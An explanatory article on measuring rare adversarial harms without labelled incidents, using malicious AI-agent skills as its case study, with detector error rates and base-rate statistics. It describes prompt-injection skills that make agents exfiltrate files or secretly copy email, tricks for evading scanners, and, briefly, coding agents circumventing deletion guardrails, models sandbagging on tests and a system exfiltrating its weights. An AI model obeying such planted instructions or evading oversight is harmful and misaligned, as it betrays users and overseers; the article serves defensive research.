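# Learning about rare adversarial harms before any labelled incidents exist

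## What it means to have no labelled incidents

Researchers in computer security and AI safety often have to study a harm before anyone has collected confirmed real examples of it. A label here is a recorded judgement that an item, such as a file, an event or a conversation, is or is not a case of the harm. Researchers normally use labels to measure how common a harm is and to check whether a detector for it works. There may be no labels for a new kind of attack, or for a kind of model misbehaviour known mainly from laboratory tests, but people still have to decide how worried to be and what to build.

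Agent skills were in this position in January 2026. An AI agent is a language model that can carry out tasks on a computer, such as running commands or sending email. A skill is a package of written instructions, with optional code, that a user installs to extend the agent. The AI company Anthropic introduced the format on October 16, 2025, in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*. In December 2025, Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two public registries for *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026). A month later, those registries held over 98,000. Liu, Chen and colleagues wrote in *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) that nobody had studied the security of skills properly, because labelled threat data was lacking.

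Anthropic had warned in its launch post that a malicious skill might direct the agent to send private data elsewhere. In December 2025 Cato CTRL, a threat research team, built a "GIF Creator" skill that silently downloaded and ran ransomware. Liu, Wang and colleagues built a scanner that found at least one security weakness in 26.1% of the 31,132 skills they analysed, but it could not reliably distinguish code written to steal from careless code, or from patterns that merely could enable harm. Defenders therefore had about 8,000 suspicious skills but no list of skills that anyone had confirmed as malicious.

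That changed within weeks. Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among the 98,380 they collected. The security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, the registry for an agent called OpenClaw, and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. By February 16, Koi had counted 824, and the registry had grown past 10,700 skills. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026), a notice dated February 4, places the discovery of the first 230 or so between January 27 and February 1. Skills are a useful example because, with these later counts, we can look back and ask what the empty record of early January meant.

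### How a malicious skill works

A skill is a folder with a text file named SKILL.md, which holds a name, a description and instructions. When the agent starts, it reads only the names and descriptions of the installed skills. If a task seems to match a skill, the agent reads the full instructions and may run scripts from the folder, usually with all the privileges of the user who installed the skill.

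An attacker can work through a skill's code or its instructions, which Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) call the code channel and the instruction channel in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*. A skill named math-calculator used the code channel. Its calculation script opened a connection that gave a remote attacker control of the machine. Their example of the instruction channel is a skill for summarising spreadsheets whose last step tells the agent to upload the file to an outside address, supposedly for validation. This attack needs no malicious code. It is a form of prompt injection, which means planting text where an AI system will read it so that the system acts against its user.

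### Four situations behind an empty record

"There are no known incidents" can describe four quite different states of the world.

The harm may not have happened. Before October 2025 there were no agent skills in this format, so no malicious ones could have hurt anybody. Planning for severe AI risks often starts from this state. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which developers have to prepare defences before they have clear evidence of the capabilities that would make those defences necessary. The ransomware skill from Cato CTRL also fits here. It shows that the attack is feasible, but it doesn't count as a real attack because researchers made it themselves.

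A lack of labelled incidents can also mean that the harm has happened and nobody saw it. In hindsight, this was true of the two registries in early January. Liu, Chen and colleagues describe a three-month period in which malicious skills went undetected and users had no way to tell them from harmless ones. Some attackers also tried to keep victims from noticing anything. One email skill contained instructions for the agent to add the attacker's address as a hidden recipient without asking permission or mentioning it in the conversation, so the user would have seen ordinary email going out.

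Screening narrows this gap but doesn't close it. Between February and May 2026, after ClawHub had begun to scan its skills, Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that the scanners had not blocked. One skill's author had added 22 megabytes of filler to a file, because many scanners skip files above a certain size. Another company had publicly disclosed that skill in March, but ClawHub's checks continued to pass it, and users could still download it in mid-May. Calling a harm "unseen" therefore requires saying who has not seen it.

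People also see some harm without recording it. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers realised harm but not near misses. If a user spots the hidden recipient before any mail leaves, a register that follows the Act's definition would not include it. Established high-risk industries routinely collect near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents, so much of what operators know depends on people reporting what they see. That figure cannot include incidents that people noticed but did not report, and it does not show how many there were.

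In the last situation, the records exist, but nobody has recognised them as instances of one thing. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for signs of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals by an AI system. They searched more than 183,420 transcripts of conversations with AI systems that users had already posted publicly on the social network X, and identified 698 scheming-related incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. Existing incident databases draw mostly on news reports, which rarely cover events such as a coding agent ignoring an instruction. The 698 incidents include behaviour that was misaligned but not covert, or covert but not misaligned. The researchers detected no catastrophic incident, but their evidence alone cannot show whether none occurred or none left a trace on X.

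Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, break the route into a public database into six filters. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, make a record that survives, and pass that record to someone who reports it; the database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's scope. They also argue that a raw count mixes up three quantities, which one can write as a product:

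expected count = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms that reach the record

Exposure here means the amount of use in which the harm could have occurred. One would expect a count of zero if any of the three is small enough. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six filters lets through half of what reaches it. Then one harm in 64 gets into the database, so a thousand harms would leave about 16 entries, and fifty would leave fewer than one on average.

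Real filters also let some harms through more easily than others. Mengesha and colleagues contrast a chatbot's shocking answer to an American customer, which passes easily, with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country. The model penalises people from certain postcodes, and the lender replaces it before anyone names the pattern.

The distinction matters because a remedy for one situation can be useless in another. The victims of the hidden recipient had nothing to report, so a better reporting form would not have helped them. A better scanner does little when users already see the problem but have nowhere to report it.

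### Adversaries, human and artificial

A harm is adversarial when someone or something chooses its action with the defence in mind. Many harms are not adversarial. For example, Liu, Wang and colleagues list negligent developers among the people who publish dangerous skills, alongside malicious authors and attackers who take over a previously harmless skill. A negligent developer doesn't care what a scanner looks for, so a scanner that catches most careless code this month will probably do about as well next month.

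A malicious author has an interest in avoiding detection. Koi found attackers who put their Windows malware in a password-protected archive, which automated scanners cannot look inside. Two other skills contained a backdoor around line 180 of otherwise working code, well away from the installation steps where reviewers tend to look. When attackers hide their work like this, a detector's failure to flag anything is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for accidents, and a measured detection rate may not hold if the attackers change their methods.

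An adversary can be a person or an AI, and the two should be kept separate. Shah and colleagues sort AI risks partly by who has bad intent. In misuse "the user is an adversary", in misalignment "the AI is an adversary", and in mistakes nobody is. Their example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid and overloads a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Their misuse category is slightly too narrow for skills, because the user of a malicious skill is the victim. A better definition covers anyone who attacks with an AI system, such as a hacker who asks a model for help, or through one, such as the publisher of a malicious skill.

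The second adversary is a model that itself acts against its users or operators. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that some coding agents got around guardrails against deleting files, and important files were lost as a result.

Human and model adversaries learn about the defence in different ways. A person can study a scanner from outside, because the source code of several scanners that registries use is public and ClawHub displays scan results next to each skill. A model may infer from its instructions that it is being tested, and behave accordingly. Researchers call this sandbagging when the model hides what it can do for its own purposes. The test is part of the defence against a model, so a reassuring result may mean either that the model is harmless or that it recognised the test and changed its behaviour.

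If an agent copies mail to a stranger because an attacker's skill contains instructions to do so, the case still counts as a human attack, since the attacker chose the act. In a log of the agent's actions, such an attack can look much like misalignment. A case can also involve both, as in the example Shah and colleagues mention of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model.

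### The two-by-two table

Defenders look for malicious skills using static or dynamic analysis. Static analysis inspects a skill's code and text without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the skill in an isolated, instrumented environment and records what it does, such as the files it opens and the internet addresses it contacts. Both usually end in a flag or no flag, which one can compare with whether the skill is actually malicious.

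Take an invented registry of 100 skills, of which 10 are malicious, and a detector that flags 18:

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 81 | 82 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Suppose 10 of 100 items are cases, and a detector flags 9 of them along with 9 of the 90 harmless items. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all items that are cases (10 of 100, or 10%). Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of cases that the detector flags (9 of 10, or 90%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags (9 of 90, or 10%). Precision, which epidemiologists call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged items that are cases (9 of 18, or 50%).

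Precision, unlike sensitivity and the false-positive rate, depends on the base rate. Yang and colleagues tested six detectors on a collection of labelled skills. The detector with the best overall score caught 822 of 884 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 37 of 589 harmless ones. That gives a sensitivity of 93.0%, a false-positive rate of 6.3% and a precision of 95.7%, but about 60% of the skills in the test were malicious. If the detector kept the same sensitivity and false-positive rate in a registry of 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious, it would flag 93 malicious skills and about 620 harmless ones, and its precision would fall to 13%.

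All of these measures need the columns of the table, which only labels can supply. Without labels, an observer has only the totals on the right, 18 flagged and 82 not. When Yang and colleagues collected scan results for some 84,000 skills on ClawHub, one scanner had reported high-risk findings for 50.4% of skills and another for 28.0%. Neither number is an estimate of how many skills were malicious, and we can't tell from the gap between them which scanner was closer to the true figure.

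### Ways of working without labels

Researchers have several ways around the missing columns, and each answers a different question.

- Static and dynamic analysis of suspects: which of the items already in circulation are cases?
- Constructed attacks, which researchers or models make for the purpose: would a given defence catch an attack of a given design? *MalSkillBench* (2026), a test collection, keeps 703 malicious skills from real use separate from 3,214 generated ones.
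- Forecasts from small tests: how often will a model misbehave across a very large number of uses, given what it does in a limited number of trials?
- Honeypots, which are decoys with no legitimate use: what does an attacker, or a model, do with a target that looks real? Zenity Labs' *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You* describes a network of decoy AI services, which the company set up because most AI security research still takes place in the laboratory.
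- Active case-finding, a practice from epidemiology: how many cases exist in a population, including those that never reached an incident database?

Each of them also needs a written rule for what counts as a case. When Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues had labelled malicious, they agreed with the label for 95 of them.

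## What counts as a case: harm, intent and evidence

Measuring how common malicious skills are requires a case definition, the written criteria for which skills count as cases. Researchers using different criteria have published figures from 0.16% to 45.8%. The lowest comes from *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which reports 157 confirmed malicious skills. The same paper cites a figure of 10.7% for a Cisco scanner. The highest comes from skillspector, an NVIDIA scanner that ClawHub runs on its skills.

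| Figure | What it counts | Population |
|---|---|---|
| 26.1% | Skills with at least one of 14 risky patterns (Liu, Wang and colleagues) | 31,132 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, December 2025 |
| 10.7% | Skills that Cisco's scanner rated critical (cited by Liu, Chen and colleagues) | The researchers' own dataset, according to their reference list |
| 45.8% | Skills that skillspector marked "do not install" (Yang and colleagues) | 84,560 skills from ClawHub, 2026 |
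| 0.16% | Skills that two reviewers confirmed as malicious after test runs (Liu, Chen and colleagues) | 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January 2026 |

The first and last figures come from the same two registries, a month apart, so most of the gap between them must come from the definitions. Liu, Wang and colleagues counted patterns as mild as relying on a software package without fixing its version. Skills with nothing worse than such sloppiness made up 12.8% of the total. Another 8.1% had patterns that could be negligence or attack, and 5.2% had patterns the researchers considered likely to be malicious. Even that last group may include skills that aren't malicious, because when the researchers read the 87 highest-risk skills by hand, they found clear signs of malicious intent in only 23.

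Liu, Chen and colleagues used a much stricter definition. A skill had to show a listed behaviour, such as stealing credentials or running code fetched from outside, and its implementation had to indicate deliberate abuse. *MalSkills* (2026) reports a similarly low count from a different population. Two researchers read 620 flagged skills, out of 150,108 in seven registries, and judged 400 malicious, or 0.27% of the total.

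The measured rate also depends on what counts as one case. One publisher produced 85 of the 157 confirmed skills by filling in a single template with different brand names. Without that publisher, the rate falls from 0.16% to 0.07%.

The 10.7% is hard to interpret because it appears in the paper's text as the share of skills rated critical, but in the reference list as a false-positive rate. The two are almost equal when nearly all skills are harmless, but only a false-positive rate implies that the ratings were wrong.

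The 45.8% reflects a scoring rule in which Skillspector adds up the severity scores of its findings, multiplies the sum if the skill contains executable scripts, and advises against installation above a threshold. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found scripts in 44.1% of ClawHub skills, against 11.8% to 15.7% in three other sources. In the December 2025 data, 40.6% of skills with scripts had a risky pattern, compared with 24.2% of those without. If those two rates had held on ClawHub, its larger share of skills with scripts would alone have raised the 26.1% to about 31%.

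Holzbauer and colleagues also compared five scanners on the 27,111 skills from the registry Skills.sh that all five had examined. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 skills, or 31.0%. Two or more flagged 8.7%, and all five agreed on just 33 skills, or 0.12%. So changing how many scanners have to agree can produce almost the whole range of published figures from a single set of skills.

A definition also has to specify who is harmed. In *HarmfulSkillBench*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues looked for skills whose intended use breaks AI companies' usage policies, treating the user as the attacker and other people as the victims. By the usage-policy standard, 4.93% of 98,440 skills on ClawHub and skills.rest counted as harmful in March 2026, including skills that give medical or financial advice without human review or a notice that AI is involved.

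That percentage also depends on a cut-off. A language model scored each skill from 0 to 1, and Jiang and colleagues counted those above 0.60. On 500 skills that people had labelled, raising the cut-off to 0.90 would have increased precision from 74% to 89% and cut sensitivity from 92% to 28%. All 500 had scored at least 0.50, so these sensitivities exclude any harmful skills that the model scored lower.

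### Suspected, probable and confirmed cases

Epidemiologists grade cases by the strength of the evidence. In the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016, the World Health Organization used three grades. A person with a sudden high fever who had been in contact with an Ebola patient was a suspected case. A suspected case became probable if, for example, the person died before anyone took a sample but had a known link to a confirmed case. A confirmed case had a positive laboratory test. Health authorities counted about 28,600 cases across all three grades, and laboratories confirmed about 15,200 of them. The rest included people who had Ebola but were never tested, and people who had something else.

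A broad definition catches more true cases early, when missing one is especially harmful, but reviewers have to sort out the false ones. The annotators who checked Liu, Wang and colleagues' scanner spent 15 to 30 minutes on each skill. At that pace, reviewing all 8,126 flagged skills would take about 2,000 to 4,000 hours. A broad definition also makes attackers harder to study, because careless developers outnumber them in the data.

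A narrow definition gives investigators cleaner but possibly unrepresentative examples. Liu, Chen and colleagues stopped each test run after 60 seconds, so they could not confirm an attack that starts the next day. Their 157 skills are therefore a better guide to immediate attacks than to delayed ones.

One could grade skills the same way. A skill would be suspected when a scanner or user flags it, probable when reviewers who read the files conclude that it would act against its user, and confirmed when somebody has watched it do so in an isolated environment. The analogy with Ebola fails at the last step, because a laboratory can test for a virus but no test run can show what an author intended. A program that sends a file to an outside address behaves the same whether its author meant to steal the file or misconfigured a backup.

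### A grid of intent and harm

In their November 2026 study of skill detectors, Yang and colleagues asked separately whether a skill is designed to compromise its user (intent) and whether its behaviour can cause damage, whatever its author wanted (harm).

| Intent | Can cause harm | No harm identified |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | Malicious |
| Uncertain | Suspicious | Suspicious |
| Legitimate | Risky | Benign |

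Harm affects the label only when the intent is legitimate. An attempt at theft is labelled malicious even if it fails, while a well-meant tool that endangers its user is labelled risky. Hidden instructions with no explanation fall in the middle row, because a reviewer cannot tell what they are for.

They used the grid to check existing labels before testing any detector. Two of their seven datasets contain skills from public registries. In the first, the set of 157, they upheld 95 skills as malicious and reclassified 34 as benign. The second is the part of the MalSkillBench collection that came from real use. Removing duplicates reduced it from 703 skills to 193, of which they upheld 148 as malicious and reclassified 19 as benign. They classed the remaining 54 skills across both sets as risky or suspicious, and dropped them from the test because the detectors do not have separate categories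 for them.

The other five datasets, the generated part of MalSkillBench, SkillTrustBench, SkillBench-1650, OASB and Skill-Inject, consist of constructed attacks with benign skills for comparison. The researchers kept the original labels for these because the datasets' makers knew which skills they had built as attacks. The full test set had 886 malicious skills, of which only 243 came from real use, and 591 benign ones.

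Registries run four of the six detectors, and the other two come from the community. Some apply fixed rules, some use a language model, and two can run with rules alone or with a model added. The ranges below cover the models Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.4.

| Detector | Method | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own moderation engine | Rules | 7.4% | 0% |
| skillscan-security (community) | Rules | 85.1% | 50.4% |
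| skill-scanner (Cisco) | Rules | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| skill-scanner (Cisco) | Rules and model | 88.1–95.1% | 16.6–17.8% |
| skillspector (NVIDIA) | Rules | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| skillspector (NVIDIA) | Rules and model | 68.7–94.2% | 7.0–22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | Model as agent | 79.8–87.5% | 7.3–13.6% |
| skill-vetter (community) | Model as agent | 92.4–94.6% | 6.3–30.8% |

Models clearly help, but the results behind these averages differ greatly between datasets. With DeepSeek-V4, AI-Infra-Guard caught 96.8% of the malicious skills in OASB but 9.5% of the 95 upheld real ones. Constructed attacks tend to differ plainly from the harmless skills beside them. In the set of 157, the two classes look alike because an earlier team had called every benign skill malicious. A single scan is also not a dependable label. When the researchers ran AI-Infra-Guard three times with Qwen3.6, its verdict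 changed for 64.3% of the skills in that set.

The researchers then looked into why the detectors erred. Of 2,790 findings behind false alarms, 36% concerned access to credentials or local data. For example, one detector blocked a phone-call skill for sending its access key to the service that had issued it, which is a normal way to log in. Another 19% concerned code that an attacker might exploit, though the detectors had usually not established that an attacker could reach it. Some wording also caused false alarms. One skill told the agent not to ask for permission before starting the third phase of a task, and a detector mistook this for an attempt to bypass the user's consent.

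Rule-based detectors missed attacks mostly because no rule matched, especially when the attack was a plain-English instruction. Detectors that use a model usually identified the malicious content but still let the skill through. This accounted for 64.3% to 90.4% of their misses, depending on the detector. Skill-vetter did this in 151 of its 177 misses, most often on the grounds that the folder contained no executable code. AI-Infra-Guard identified an instruction to bias company valuations, then dismissed it as a compliance matter.

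Many of these errors are disagreements about what counts as a case. A detector that excludes biased valuations is using a narrower definition than the people scoring it. Yang and colleagues tried to reduce such errors by adding text to skill-vetter's instructions about what does and does not count as an attack. On 300 fresh skills from MalSkillBench, half of them malicious, the GPT-5.4 version's average false alarms fell from 66.3 to 8.7 and its average misses from 10.7 to 6.3. The gain did not carry over to every test, and the revised version using Qwen3.6 still missed about 114 of 154 malicious skills in a collection that had not been used in the error analysis.

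### Two verdicts on the same 157 skills

The relabelling puts 62 published cases in dispute, though the first team had reasonable evidence for them. Two reviewers independently assessed each skill, and both had to rate it at least "probable" on a three-point scale. They agreed 94.5% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (this measure corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). The first team also had logs of what each skill did when it ran. Yang and colleagues obtained the instructions and accompanying files, but files alone can leave a skill's purpose unclear when a record of network traffic would settle it.

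The two reviewers' high agreement shows that they applied one definition in the same way, but the definition could still be wrong. They had also written the patterns that selected the candidates. Missing logs are unlikely to explain why the later team judged 34 skills "benign", because a reviewer who merely lacked evidence could have chosen "suspicious".

The dispute is larger than the overall rate of 61% suggests, because one publisher submitted 85 near-identical skills. The later reviewers rejected 62 skills, so they cannot have rejected all 85. If they treated the template consistently, they upheld all 85 copies and only 10 of the other 72 skills. The overall rate would then mostly reflect a single decision about that template.

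Liu, Chen and colleagues reported all 157 skills to the registries, which had removed 147 by the time the paper was submitted and eventually removed or delisted the rest. They argue that the removals validate the labels, because registry operators can see user reports and download logs that outsiders cannot.

Removal shows that the operators took the reports seriously, but it is weaker evidence that any particular skill was malicious. The operators had received a file of evidence against each skill, and a registry loses little by delisting a stranger's free skill. Nobody tested whether they would also remove harmless skills that came with similar reports. The registries also removed the 62 skills that the later team did not uphold as malicious, so we can't use removal to decide which team was right.

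Skills also disappear for ordinary reasons. Liu, Wang and colleagues discarded 17.3% of the skills they first collected because the code repositories were gone. Holzbauer and colleagues found 21,800 skills that registries still listed but that no longer existed in their repositories. A 17.3% loss rate would account for about 27 of the 157, so the reports probably caused most of the removals. But a skill's disappearance alone is poor evidence that anyone judged it malicious.

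### Hard cases

Penetration testers attack computer systems with the owner's permission, and their tools have to read credentials and search for sensitive files. Liu, Wang and colleagues flagged 67.4% of the security skills in a sample. After reading 60 of the flagged skills, they judged that 68.3% behaved like legitimate tools, so they lowered their estimated rate to 21.4%. Liu, Chen and colleagues treated such tools as benign. Under Jiang and colleagues' definition, the same tool might well be a case, since it could help its user attack somebody else. Jiang and colleagues' model received only a skill's name, description and section headings, and even the full files would not show whether the target's owner had agreed.

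Telemetry, the usage data that software sends back to its maker, is harder to classify when the maker has not disclosed it. Liu, Wang and colleagues counted harmless telemetry and update calls among their scanner's false positives. Liu, Chen and colleagues can class a skill as malicious for an undocumented capability if the skill also shows deliberate abuse. A skill they confirmed as malicious collected passwords and access keys and sent them to an address presented as an analytics service. On the grid, a skill that secretly counts its own installations could be benign or suspicious, depending on how a reviewer interprets the secrecy. A definition would be easier to apply if it listed the data concerned, so that a skill counted as a case if it sent credentials or private files without permission, but not if it sent an anonymous count of installations.

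Counting dormant code could change the total more than anything else. Liu, Chen and colleagues reviewed 413 of the 4,130 skills that had looked suspicious but were not confirmed by their tests. They found dormant triggers in 93.2%, such as code that waits 24 hours or runs only on a company's live servers. If that share held for all 4,130 and every skill with a dormant trigger counted as a case, prevalence would rise from 0.16% to about 4%. Under the grid, these skills would count wherever the code makes malicious intent plain, because harm need not have occurred.

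There is reason to doubt that so many of these skills are malware. Holzbauer and colleagues had a language model compare 2,887 flagged skills with the software projects around them, and only 15 still looked suspicious. Two researchers then inspected 18 of the projects by hand and judged all of them benign. An attacker could fool this check by building a convincing project around a malicious skill, and these skills came from a different mix of sources. Even so, the results would be surprising if more than nine in ten suspicious skills were dormant malware. It seems better to treat a trigger as grounds for suspicion until someone establishes what it activates.

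PromptLock's behaviour was clear, but its origin was at first misunderstood. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware in samples on VirusTotal, where people upload suspicious files for scanning. The program used an open-weight model from OpenAI to write scripts that searched a victim's files, copied them out and encrypted them. ESET said that it had seen no attacks and that the program looked like a proof of concept. It turned out to be a research prototype from New York University, described in the paper *Ransomware 3.0* (2025). Its makers had uploaded it to VirusTotal while testing it.

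A program should count as a real attack only if somebody used it, or tried to, against a person who had not agreed to it. By that standard, the right entry for PromptLock in August 2025 was malware of unknown origin with no known victim. More test runs would not have corrected the error, since the prototype could do what ransomware does. The grid would not have corrected it either, because the program was designed to compromise whoever ran it.

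## What can be concluded from rare cases or none

A case definition lets researchers count cases, but for a new harm the count is often zero or very small. The conclusions they can draw from such a count depend mainly on how many chances the harm had to occur and how often a detector wrongly flags harmless items.

### No cases in n trials

Suppose each of n trials has the same probability p of producing a case, and no trial affects another. A trial could be a skill that a reviewer reads or an operation that a surgeon performs. A single trial produces no case with probability 1 − p, so all n trials produce none with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out values of p that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The boundary is the value that solves

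(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If n independent trials produce no cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, more than 95% of series of n trials would contain at least one case.

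| Trials without a case | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million |

*If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) set out the rule for doctors. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for any series of more than 30 patients. Endoscopic surgery was growing fast, and Eypasch and colleagues were worried about surgeons who claimed to have had no deaths, or even no complications. A surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations could still have a death rate of 1 in 100, which would mean about three deaths in the next 300.

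Liu, Chen and colleagues found malicious skills at a rate of 0.16%. At that rate, a reviewer who read 300 randomly chosen skills would have a 62% chance of finding no malicious ones. The reviewer would then calculate an upper bound of 1%, which is correct but about six times the true rate. With 3,000 skills, the chance of finding none falls below 1%.

Statistical software often reports a slightly higher bound, about 3.7/n, because it calculates a two-sided 95% interval. Such an interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, but a rate can't be below zero, so with no cases all the possible error is on one side. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that the interval therefore gives 97.5% confidence.

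Treating an upper bound as an estimate can distort decisions. Suppose reviewers check 300 skills in registry A and find none that are malicious, then check 3,000 in registry B and find 15. The 95% upper bounds on the malicious share are 1% for A and 0.77% for B. A manager who ranked the registries by those bounds would send more reviewers to A, even though malicious skills have been found only in B.

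Bayesian statisticians instead start from a prior, which describes how likely each possible rate seemed before anyone looked at the data, and then update it with the data. With a flat prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the expected rate is (cases + 1)/(trials + 2). That gives 0.33% for A and 0.53% for B, which reverses the ranking. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends building existing knowledge into the prior. It warns that upper bounds and flat priors, chosen out of caution, can backfire when someone uses the numbers in a later decision.

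With so little data, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. An analyst might expect a rate of 1 in 1,000 and hold that view as firmly as if it came from 1,000 earlier skills. After 300 clean skills, the analyst's expected rate falls only from 0.10% to 0.08%. A colleague who starts at 1 in 100, with the weight of 100 earlier skills, ends at 0.25%. If nobody has observed the harm, neither can easily show that the other's starting point was wrong. The rule of three doesn't use a prior, so it at least gives both of them the same bound.

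*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several upper bounds compounds their pessimism. If reviewers test for 20 kinds of attack and see no incidents in 300 trials of each, the separate 95% bounds are about 1% each and add up to 20%. Under flat priors, the 95% bound on the total is only about 9%, because all 20 rates are very unlikely to be near their upper limits at once.

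### A few cases among many harmless items

When there are some cases, a detector has to find them among a much larger number of harmless items. Let b be the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. A randomly chosen item is a case that the detector flags with probability s × b, and a harmless item that it flags with probability f × (1 − b). Precision is the first of these as a share of all flags:

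precision = s × b / [s × b + f × (1 − b)]

At its best in the tests by Yang and colleagues, skill-vetter missed 7.0% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless ones. In a registry of 100,000 skills, 160 of them malicious, a detector with those error rates would flag about 149 malicious skills and about 6,290 harmless ones. Its precision would be 149 / 6,439, or 2.3%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about software that watches computer logs for break-ins. Its example is a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so only 20 of the million records are signs of an intrusion. Even if the software flagged all 20, it could falsely flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it falsely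 flagged 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson expected the site's security officer to stop responding well before alarms became that unreliable, because research on operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that people lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time.

Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit intrusion detection software more than missed intrusions do. The same is true of detecting malicious skills. Catching all 160 malicious skills at the same false-positive rate would raise precision only from 2.3% to 2.5%. Reaching 50% precision without catching any more of them would require cutting the false-positive rate from 6.3% to 0.15%.

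Adding a second check can be an easier way to do this than improving the detector. Suppose the second check has the same error rates, examines only the skills that the first one flagged, and makes its mistakes independently. Each such check multiplies the odds that a skill it flags is malicious by s/f, about 15 here.

| Skills remaining | Malicious | Harmless | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole registry | 160 | 99,840 | 0.16% |
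| Flagged by one check | 149 | 6,290 | 2.3% |
| Flagged by two checks | 138 | 396 | 26% |
| Flagged by three checks | 129 | 25 | 84% |

Each additional check lets a few more malicious skills through, raising the total missed from 11 after one check to 31 after three, but the checks save a lot of labour. At 15 to 30 minutes a skill, people would need 1,600 to 3,200 hours to read the 6,439 flagged skills, but 130 to 270 hours to read the 534 that remain after two checks. Scanning all 100,000 skills with skill-vetter and the open-weight model Qwen3.6 would cost about $116, based on the average cost reported by Yang and colleagues.

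Those gains depend on the two checks making independent errors, and the errors of automated detectors are not very independent. Yang and colleagues studied seven detection modes that produced false alarms, and in every mode, access to credentials or local data caused some of those alarms. If the second detector repeated half of the first one's false alarms, precision after two checks would be about 4%, not 26%. A person who reads the code, or a test run that records what the skill does, is less likely than a second detector to repeat the first one's mistakes.

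A small test set can also make a detector look more precise than it is. ClawHub's own moderation engine raised no false alarms on the 591 harmless skills in the test, so its measured precision was 100%. But by the rule of three, its false-positive rate could be as high as 0.5%, which would mean about 500 false alarms in the registry of 100,000 skills. The engine catches only 7.4% of malicious skills, so it would find about 12 of the 160. Its precision could therefore be as low as 2.3%, no better than skill-vetter's.

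Defenders still have to decide what to do with an alarm that is probably false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the system useless, and it proposes "waiting-time policies" as a middle course. A skill registry could delay publishing a flagged skill until a second check has finished, which would harm an honest developer much less than a ban.

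### From "nothing reported" to "the risk is low"

People often infer from a lack of reports that a harm is rare. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. If cases had occurred, somebody would have noticed and reported them.
2. The harm had many chances to occur.
3. Those chances were independent of one another.
4. The future will resemble the past.

If all four hold, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate. This does not by itself bound the risk, which also depends on how bad each case is and how many there will be. A rate of 1 in a million would mean about 1,000 cases in a billion uses, and extrapolating to larger deployments has its own difficulties.

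A death on the operating table is hard to miss, but for other harms, only a share s of cases may be recorded. The chance that a trial produces a recorded case is then s × p, and the bound on p becomes 3/(s × n). In the earlier illustration with six filters, s was 1/64, so three million uses with no reports would be compatible with 64 cases per million, or 192 unreported cases so far.

An attacker can push the sensitivity s towards zero, and if s is zero for some kind of attack, no number of clean scans limits how common that attack is. ClawHub's engine caught 41.2% of the 148 real malicious skills that Yang and colleagues upheld from MalSkillBench, but none of the 95 they upheld from the older set of 157. Even at the engine's average sensitivity of 7.4%, a pass barely changes the chance that a skill is malicious. In a registry where 0.160% of skills are malicious, 0.148% of those that pass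 the engine are malicious, compared with 0.012% of those that pass skill-vetter.

Investigators can estimate s by planting known cases and counting how many are found. This works best for accidents, since a planted attack may be easier to find than a real one whose author has tried to hide it.

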